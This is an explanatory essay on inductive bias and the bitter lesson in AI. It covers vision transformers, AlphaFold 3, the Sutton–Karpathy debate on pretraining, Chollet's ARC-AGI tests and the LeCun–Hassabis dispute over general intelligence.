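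Sutton wanted designers to build in general methods that let a system discover the world's complexity for itself. Such a system still has biases, because any method for finding things has to look in some places before others. He expected general ways of searching and learning to remain useful as computation grows, but warned against building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetries. McCarthy wanted a robot child to start with a similar set of ideas.

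The line between the two kinds of bias is hard to draw. Sutton praised modern vision networks for using only convolution and certain invariances, but convolution is itself an idea about space and symmetry. If his lesson is right, convolution might also be replaced once there is enough data. Ebtekar and colleagues note that designs with weaker built-in structure have largely replaced convolutional networks, and several experiments show the drawbacks of this change.

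### Trading built-in structure for data

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2021) applied a nearly unchanged transformer to photographs. This vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and treats them like the words of a sentence. Its design doesn't specify which squares are neighbours, so it has to learn that from the images. When both were trained on about 1.3 million photographs, convolutional networks of similar size did better. The transformer overtook them as the researchers used larger collections, first of 14 million images and then of about 300 million.

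Later work showed that the missing knowledge can be supplied in other ways. In *ConViT* (2021), d'Ascoli and colleagues set some of a transformer's layers to behave like a convolution at the start of training, but left them free to change. This helped much more when data were scarce. Trained on 5 percent of the 1.3 million photographs, the network got about 48 percent of test images right, compared with 35 percent for a plain vision transformer. Trained on all the photographs, it got 81 percent right, compared with 80 percent.

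Touvron and colleagues (2021) got a vision transformer to compete with convolutional networks using only the 1.3 million photographs. They trained it on cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of each picture, which built in the knowledge that a flipped cat is still a cat. The network did even better when it also learned to imitate a convolutional network. In both cases the designers moved knowledge out of the architecture and into the training data.

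The bias towards convolution also was not much of a handicap at large scale. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and found that they performed as well as vision transformers trained with a similar amount of computation. Earlier comparisons had partly reflected differences in how much computation each design received. The evidence from images therefore supports Sutton's claim that more data can replace built-in structure, but not the further claim that this structure hurts performance.

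Protein folding offers another test, because the built-in knowledge is exactly true. A protein's shape does not depend on which way it is facing. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021), which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, had this fact built into the part of the network that produces the shape. Abramson and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they found the built-in symmetry unnecessary and left it out of AlphaFold 3 (2024) to simplify the design. They instead trained the network on molecules that they had turned and shifted at random, and it learned to handle any position.

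Building less prior knowledge into AlphaFold 3 led to some errors. Many molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and AlphaFold 3 sometimes produced the wrong one. In one set of tests this happened in 4.4 percent of predictions, even though the input specified the correct form. The system still had a good deal of biological knowledge built in, such as comparisons with the sequences of related proteins.

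*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) examines whether it still helps to build symmetry into large networks. An equivariant network has rotational symmetry built in, so rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The networks in the study predicted how solid objects would move and collide. With limited data, those without built-in symmetry could catch up if they trained for long enough on rotated copies. But at every amount of computation tested, the networks with built-in symmetry did better. AlphaFold 3's designers gained simplicity by leaving the symmetry out, which is a good reason to do so, but it doesn't show that true knowledge stops helping.

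### Whether pretraining does the work of evolution

Many researchers saw language models as a triumph of the bitter lesson because they improve steadily with more data and computation. Sutton disagreed in *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025. He objected that such models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen when they act. Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model a prior, which it can then improve through experience. Sutton replied that a prior has to be about something real, and that predicting text sets no standard for what makes an action good.

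Sutton wants systems that learn more like animals do. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), that means acting in the world, partly out of curiosity, and continuing to learn while in use. Language models instead depend on human choices at every stage, from the text they train on to the rewards used to train them later.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepted much of this criticism. He agreed that the leading language models contain no single clean algorithm that one could simply release into the world, and thought researchers might be exploring too little. But he doubted Sutton's model of animal learning. According to DEV Community's summary of his post, he explained that a baby zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has already set much of its brain. A program that began with random weights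 and learned only from rewards would twitch its muscles at random and make no progress.

Karpathy continued that nobody can rerun evolution, but the internet holds a vast number of documents. In the post, as reprinted by MarketNews, he wrote that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", meaning that it gives a system a starting point. Training by reward can then follow, as it now does at the leading companies. He still thought the bitter lesson was correct as an ideal to pursue. He dismissed AlphaZero as a counterexample because Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

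Pretraining and evolution both give a learner its bias before it meets the task. Because of the genomic bottleneck, a zebra can inherit only compact rules for building its brain, whereas pretraining can set billions of a language model's weights individually. Evolution also tested inherited biases by whether the animals that had them survived. Text was not tested that way, but the people who wrote it had often learned from the consequences of their actions, so a model that predicts their writing picks up some of what they learned, along with their mistakes.

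Sutton's objection about priors seems too strong, because a system can get true information about its environment from a source that involves no goals or rewards. In Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero, for example, the same training by reward raised scores far more when it began from a model that had been trained on more code. Sutton's objection is stronger for actions whose results nobody has written down, because a system can't learn those results by imitation.

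When Patel interviewed him a month later, Karpathy said that pretraining both fills a model with facts and develops general abilities, such as spotting and continuing a pattern. He suspected that models are sometimes held back by relying too much on the facts, and he wanted to keep the abilities without most of the facts. That would bring pretraining closer to what the genome does.

Patel came to think the two approaches were less opposed than they looked. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as learning by reward over a very short horizon, with each predicted word fragment as a whole episode. Patel also compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were still worth burning on the way to something better. The remaining disagreement is the factual question of whether systems that learn from their own experience need human text. Sutton and Silver expect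 that they won't, and Ineffable Intelligence is spending over a billion dollars on that expectation.

### Measuring learning with priors held equal

If prior knowledge can stand in for learning, a high score does not show how well a system learns. A chess program's skill may mostly reflect the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet says it is a mistake to judge such a program as we would a person. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can reasonably infer that the person could learn other things too. We cannot infer this about a program that got its skill from its designers.

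Chollet therefore proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, his formula divides how far the system had to generalise beyond what it had seen by the sum of its prior knowledge and its experience. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a game, and the generalisation was equally hard for both. One program got 800 bits of relevant information from its designers and 100 from practice, while the other got 100 from its designers and 300 from practice. The second program's score is 2.25 times as high, because it used 400 bits in total and the first used 900. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since they depend on the length of the shortest possible program, as Solomonoff induction does.

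Chollet avoids the calculation by trying to give everyone the same priors. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. A solver sees about three pairs of grids, before and after some change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. The hidden rule is different in every puzzle, so practice at one should help little with the next. Solving them is meant to require only "core knowledge", a set of abilities that Spelke and others think children have very early. It covers objects that hold together and affect each other by contact, agents with goals, small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry and being inside something. The puzzles contain no words and require no cultural knowledge.

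For five years, AI systems did badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the test's cost limit, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computation. A harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025, and by February 2026 Google had reported a score of 84.6 percent on it for Gemini 3 Deep Think. A third version, released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and the rules.

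These scores show that the systems can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, but they are not a fair comparison of learning efficiency in Chollet's sense. The version of o3 that OpenAI tested had trained on 75 percent of the public practice puzzles, and all these models had read vastly more than any child. *Less is More* (2025) comes closer to equal terms. In it, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a network with only seven million weights on the puzzles alone, starting from random weights. The network scored about 45 percent on the original puzzles and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Even this network had help, because it trained on many copies of each puzzle with the colours swapped or the grid turned, which taught it that such changes do not matter.

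The choice of core knowledge also favours people. A test built on human priors measures how well a system learns the kind of thing humans learn, as Chollet intended. He describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense.

### The dispute over general intelligence

In December 2025 this limited sense became the subject of a public dispute. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his example that people are bad at chess because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has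 to specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he wrote that, in theory, such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that the brain is approximately such a system. He was impressed that people had invented chess at all, even though they play it imperfectly.

LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that the brain can compute everything that is computable, and argue that it would matter little if it could, because a person with finite memory, time and attention can deal with only a tiny part of all possible problems and cannot notice the rest.

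The arithmetic supports them. If mushrooms had 60 yes-or-no features instead of 20, there would be about 10¹⁸ possible descriptions, and writing down a typical rule for sorting mushrooms would take about 10¹⁸ bits. A brain with 10¹⁴ connections, each storing 30 bits, could hold about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, so a single such rule would need hundreds of times its capacity. Hassabis could reply that such rules have no pattern and nobody wants to learn them.

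Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". LeCun uses it for a system that could handle any task at all, and Hassabis for one with no fixed limit on what it could do with more resources. Both accept that a finite learner has to favour some problems over others, and so needs a bias. Hassabis's theoretical claim goes too far if he means learning from data, because a system that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one. Putnam's contrary sequences show that every learner a computer can run will fail on some computable sequence, however much time and memory it has.

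Researchers disagree about how to design AI systems. Goldfeder and colleagues think that a limited budget achieves more when devoted to a few tasks than to many, and that an AI that predicts protein structures should not also have to do laundry. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights. Many large models already send different inputs to different groups of weights, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as specialisation inside a system that looks general.

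Advocates of specialised AI systems draw partly on the no-free-lunch theorems, but these do not settle how broad a system should be. The theorems concern averages over every possible task, while the tasks people want done have a lot in common. Baxter's results show that a learner may need far fewer examples per task when it learns related tasks together. AlphaFold, the advocates' leading example, is evidence for both specialisation and breadth. AlphaFold 3 covers proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules in one system, and it was more accurate than many tools that specialised in a single kind of interaction. The right breadth depends on how much the tasks share, which only experiments can establish.

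The paper agrees with Sutton that general methods with more computation outperform methods that rely on built-in knowledge of a subject, but it distinguishes building in such knowledge from specializing in a subject. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from training specifically on proteins. Choosing that focus is a form of prior knowledge because it builds in an assumption about the environment the learner will face.

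Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of general intelligence with systems that can quickly learn any useful task, including tasks people cannot do. They would measure these systems by how fast they learn. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, without the comparison to humans. Learning quickly requires strong assumptions about the world, and they want a system to acquire these by training on unlabelled data, as language models do. But the system would predict compact summaries of what will happen next instead of the next word.

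One argument for the proposal is that errors accumulate when a model writes one word at a time. If each word has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 words are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and for 1,000 words it is practically zero. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Models that check their own work don't fit the second assumption, so the video experiment, in which predicting summaries worked and predicting pixels mostly did not, is better evidence for the proposal.
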